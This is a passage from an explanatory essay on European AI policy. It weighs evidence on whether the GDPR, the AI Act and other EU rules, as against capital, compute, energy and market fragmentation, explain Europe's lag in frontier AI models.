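The episode also shows why ownership can matter more than the place of invention. If the government had issued the same order for a Google model, British researchers at DeepMind would have lost access to a system they had helped to build in London. A European company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access, which is a large part of Mistral's sales pitch.

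According to The Decoder, some European experts want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The Oxford Internet Institute published a version of the second view, which proposes contracts that guarantee continued access and impose real penalties if a provider withdraws a service. Under this proposal, Europe would also hold enough technology of its own to make the dependence mutual. The contracts would help if a company changed its terms, but they would do little against a government order, which the company would have to obey despite its promises to customers. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from Europe's bargaining power. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe needs to race at all. She told Nolan that if Europe's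 models are only a few percentage points worse, closing the gap may not be worth the cost, and that smaller, more efficient models may serve Europe better.

Austria reportedly proposed attracting Anthropic to Europe, arguing that the EU offers stable, predictable law. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) notes the irony that European regulation had become a selling point. He doubts the plan would work, because a lab that moved to Europe would still need American chips and cloud services, which Washington could restrict instead.

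In September a group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, published a strategy for building more capacity in Europe. Their target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one…*. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of that capacity today. Europe would therefore need a larger share in four years than all countries other than the United States and China combined have now.

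## Whether regulation explains the gap

Europe has strict technology rules and few leading AI companies. Economists have found good evidence that some European regulation reduced investment and kept products off the market. But the best studies concern privacy law and French labour law, and the measured effects are much smaller than Europe's gap with the United States.

### How rules slow innovation and how they can help

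Complying with any law, including the AI Act, takes money and staff that a company could have used for research, and the burden is heaviest for small firms. The law professor Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, cites an estimate that America's 500 largest companies spent $7.8 billion preparing for the GDPR, or about $16 million each. Even a much smaller bill can lead a start-up to close or deter founders from starting one.

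Uncertainty about a new law can do as much harm as the cost of complying with it. Investors who can't tell how regulators will interpret the law may put their money elsewhere, even if the regulators would have approved the product. Limits on data are also a problem for young AI companies, which have few customers and often need other people's data. Google can learn from its own users, so a privacy law meant to restrain large companies may end up protecting them from competition.

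Rules can also delay products. In 2024 Apple held back new AI features from iPhones in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Such delays hurt European customers, but they are poor evidence that Europe cannot invent things, because an American company that stays away for a few months leaves the market to its European rivals.

The best argument that EU rules help innovation is that one European law replaces 27 national ones. Bradford makes this argument about both the GDPR and the AI Act. She also draws on the economist Michael Porter, who argued that a strict rule can push companies to solve a problem they would otherwise have ignored, and that the first to solve it has something new to sell. Under a privacy law, for example, a company that can train a good model on less personal data has an advantage. This is still mostly a prediction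 for AI.

The European Commission adds that people will use AI more if they trust it. That may be true, but distrust has not slowed adoption much. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The United States produced more notable models than any other country despite ranking 24th in adoption, at 28%, so trust probably matters more for using AI than for inventing it.

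### What the GDPR did to apps and start-ups

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and launches of new apps fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so the market lost popular apps as well as unpopular ones. If developers could predict success, higher costs would have kept out only the apps that nobody wanted. They estimated that the loss would cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32% in the long run.

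The study has no clean control group, because the GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is based and so could affect almost any app. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out its first big clean-up of the Play Store in ten years. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop. The Oxford researchers also pointed out that Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it odd that a European law would eliminate a third of its apps.

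The reply is more persuasive about the apps that disappeared than about the drop in new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. The GDPR probably kept new apps off the market, but the survey, which missed developers who had already given up, suggests a smaller effect than a halving.

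A study of venture capital has a better design. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared changes in the number of investment deals in the EU and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019, so a worldwide slump should have shown up on both sides. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), EU ventures had 26.1% fewer deals a month than if they had kept pace with American ones. The drop was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom cannot explain the drop.

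However, the data cover less than a year after the law took effect, and the drop was largest in the first six months, so some investors may just have waited. Bradford reports that American venture capital firms tripled their investments in Europe between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion. That does not look like a lasting withdrawal, although 2021 was a boom year almost everywhere. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European venture or to fund one alone. The lead investor usually judges the company and organises its financing, so Europe may have lost expertise as well as money.

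None of this measures frontier AI. The venture data stop in April 2019, before GPT-3, and many apps depend on advertising and personal data, while language models learn mostly from published text. The finding that success is unpredictable applies best to AI. Nobody can reliably pick the next Google from a list of start-ups, so a continent that funds a quarter fewer start-ups may lose about a quarter of its chances of producing such a company.

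Even so, a 26% loss of European deals is small compared with the gap between Europe and the US. Reversing it would raise the number of deals by about 35%. If notable models rose in proportion, Europe's total for 2025 would have been about 2.7 instead of two, compared with 50 for the US. The GDPR could explain more of the gap only if its effects built up year after year.

### French firms with 49 employees

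*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, separates the effect of regulation from other differences between countries by comparing firms within France. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees is otherwise much like one with 51. If the duties discourage growth, the effect should be strongest in firms just below the threshold, where a successful new product would force the firm to hire enough people to cross it.

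The data covered 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. Something other than regulation could have caused that drop, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Manufacturers normally patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as if they did not want to grow.

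Aghion and colleagues then used a model to work out the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

This is the most careful of the studies but the furthest from AI. The rules concern labour, and they reduced incremental patents but not radical innovation, which the researchers measured by how often later patents cited a patent and by how new its text was. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for an innovation valuable enough to cover the cost of the extra duties. On this evidence, rules of this kind deprive Europe of many small improvements but would not stop a lab that wanted to build the best model in the world. Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's own philanthropies, helped fund the work, though the result on radical innovation does not support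 his claim.

The study also suggests a risk in the EU's attempts to help small firms by exempting them from rules. An exemption lowers their costs but gives them a reason to stay small. The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk could similarly give developers a reason to keep their models below it. A cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations would be a sign of this.

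### The AI Act and the other rules

The effect of the AI Act itself is harder to measure. Bradford wrote in 2024 that it was too early for firm conclusions about AI regulation. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare results before and after. Economists can look for companies and investors that reacted in advance, but they then have to separate the Act's effect from that of the surge of investment in American AI after ChatGPT, which would have widened the gap anyway.

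Vittorio Colao, a former chief executive of Vodafone and now a vice chairman at the investment firm General Atlantic, judges each law separately. Asked in Turin in October 2026 whether regulation was hindering AI in Europe, he said yes, but added that "we cannot put everything in one bucket" (Constantin, 2026, *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*). He said the GDPR had been a problem, and thought the AI Act was well intentioned but "too complicated to implement". He defended copyright law against AI companies that want to train on other people's work, and called the Digital Services Act, which governs harmful content on online platforms, "a pillar of digital democracy".

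Colao's view of the GDPR fits the venture capital study, and his complaint about the AI Act fits the EU's own reasons for delaying it. Copyright is a harder case than he allows. It restricts the use of published text and images that large models are trained on, so it may matter more to a developer of such models than the GDPR does. One can think that artists deserve protection and still admit that it hinders AI development. The Digital Services Act has little to do with building models, and repealing it would probably not help Mistral.

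### Bradford's rival explanation

Bradford thinks the real causes of Europe's lag are elsewhere, though she does not deny that regulation has drawbacks. Her best argument is that Europe fell behind before its stricter rules were in place. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe's privacy law was weaker than the GDPR. From 2000, European law also protected online platforms from any general duty to monitor what their users posted, much as American law does. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010, by which time Europe had already failed to produce a comparable company.

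One of the four causes she names is the incomplete single market, which Schmidt also mentioned. The EU has 24 official languages, and national tax, consumer and media rules still differ. In 2015 only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU were sold across a border. Patient record systems differ between countries, which makes it hard for healthcare AI companies to assemble data or sell one product everywhere.

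Shallow capital markets are another explanation. European start-ups have relied more on banks, which avoid risky companies with nothing to repossess. In the United States, reforms in the late 1970s allowed pension funds to invest in venture capital, and rich universities invested in it too. European pension funds are still largely restricted from doing so. European companies can often raise their first round at home but struggle in later ones. This matters a great deal in AI, where a company needs the most money after it has shown that its model works.

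Bradford also blames bankruptcy laws that deter risky ventures by punishing founders who fail, and the lack of an active policy for attracting skilled immigrants. The talent argument may be getting weaker. The Next Web reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and that Switzerland has the most AI researchers and developers per head. But the United States still benefits from scholars who came earlier, and Switzerland is not in the EU.

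Bradford argues convincingly that regulation is not the main cause, but her conclusion that the technology gap should not be attributed to the stringency of Europe's rules is more certain than her evidence allows. She points out that EU rules fall mostly on American giants, which have kept innovating. Those companies can afford to comply, so their success is weak evidence of how the rules affect a start-up in Lyon. Other legal scholars, including Anupam Chander, argue that European privacy law was already hurting internet companies before the GDPR. Bradford also concedes that it is hard to measure how much each of her four causes contributes.

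The causes she gives also overlap with regulation. If the GDPR led investors to make fewer deals, the law caused part of Europe's shortage of capital. But the shortage is older than the GDPR. In the 1990s, institutional investors such as pension funds supplied more than half of American venture capital and at most about a third of Europe's.

### Draghi blames both

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, listed several barriers to new technology, including a lack of funding that drives companies to look for money abroad. He criticized the GDPR and the AI Act most harshly. "We are killing our companies," he said of EU legislation, according to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024).

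The report itself is milder than that remark. heise online's *Draghi competition report* describes Draghi as praising the aims of both laws but criticising their complexity, overlaps and inconsistencies. He wanted simpler rules, the GDPR applied the same way in every country, and no duplication between it and the AI Act. Much of his complaint about regulation is therefore about fragmentation, and fixing that would require giving Brussels more power over national authorities.

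Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, used Draghi's report a year later to argue for lighter regulation. He told an audience in Brussels that more than 60% of European businesses call regulation their biggest obstacle to investment. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, since the Commission has fined it billions of euros. Walker also repeated an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers inside the single market are equivalent to tariffs of 45% on goods and 110% on services. Such estimates infer barriers from how little countries trade with each other, so they also count differences in language and taste. But if the true figure for services were even a quarter as high, it would seriously handicap a software company.

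### Money, chips and electricity

Mistral's record €3 billion round was worth about $3.5 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. At that rate, about $600 million a day, Amazon would spend the equivalent of Mistral's round in less than six days. Some of the money goes on warehouses, but most of the growth in spending is on data centres.

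The difference is similar across the industry. The Next Web reports that private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, including $218 billion in California. According to an older comparison that Bradford cited in 2024, American companies invested six times as much in AI as European ones.

Colao is less worried about this. He said in Turin that good AI start-ups will still find capital, and Mistral did, partly in South Korea and the United States. He is probably right about start-ups that need tens of millions. But frontier developers need billions before they can be sure of any return, and few European funds are large enough to take that risk.

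Computing capacity depends mostly on money, because a company that can pay for chips can rent them in another country. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to Stanciuc. Margrethe Vestager and Philippe Aghion, who also led the French study, have set a target of 15%. Because the world total is growing too, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to reach that share. Their group wants a coalition of willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain as leverage, above all ASML's chip-making machines. The group emphasises building capacity and bargaining power, which would make little sense if lighter rules could close the gap.

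Energy prices are another common explanation. The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* lists rising energy costs among the pressures that led it to ask Draghi for his report. But electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of training a model. Suppose 10,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, run for 29 days, which is enough to reach the AI Act's threshold. They would use about 9,700 megawatt-hours, which costs roughly €1 million at €100 per megawatt-hour. The computing for such a run costs well over ten times as much, so doubling the electricity price would matter but would not be decisive.

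Expensive power may explain why companies have built so little data centre capacity in Europe, since data centres run all year and serve millions of users. It is a weak explanation for why a lab in Paris does not train the best model, because the lab can rent chips abroad.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's progress suggests that regulation alone doesn't prevent a country from inventing AI. Since August 2023 China has held companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what their models produce, which must respect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Yet China's count of notable models rose from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the best American one on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous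 answers. With a gap of that size, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

China regulates AI heavily and still produces excellent models, but that doesn't show that European rules are harmless. China's rules mostly control what the public sees and exempt models that developers keep for research. Chinese companies also have a huge home market, largely closed to their American rivals, and a government that wants them to win. A rule that makes a European start-up lose its only early customers may therefore do little harm to a Chinese company.

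China is also a problem for the capital explanation. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, a twenty-third of the American figure. Stanford's researchers warn that this probably understates the total because the state invests through its own funds. Even so, a country does not seem to need money on the American scale to come close to the frontier, and Europe may be behind partly because it spreads its money across too many countries and companies.

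The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and, according to Bradford, has the most developed capital markets in Europe, but Stanford credited it with only one notable model in 2025. That counts against the idea that Europe would have many leading models without the Act. It is a weak test, however, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last five months of 2025, and British companies that sell in the EU have to follow the Act there anyway.

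Britain also kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened without European privacy law. Leaving the single market should have hurt its technology companies regardless of its AI policy. The British count also seems to leave out most of DeepMind's work.
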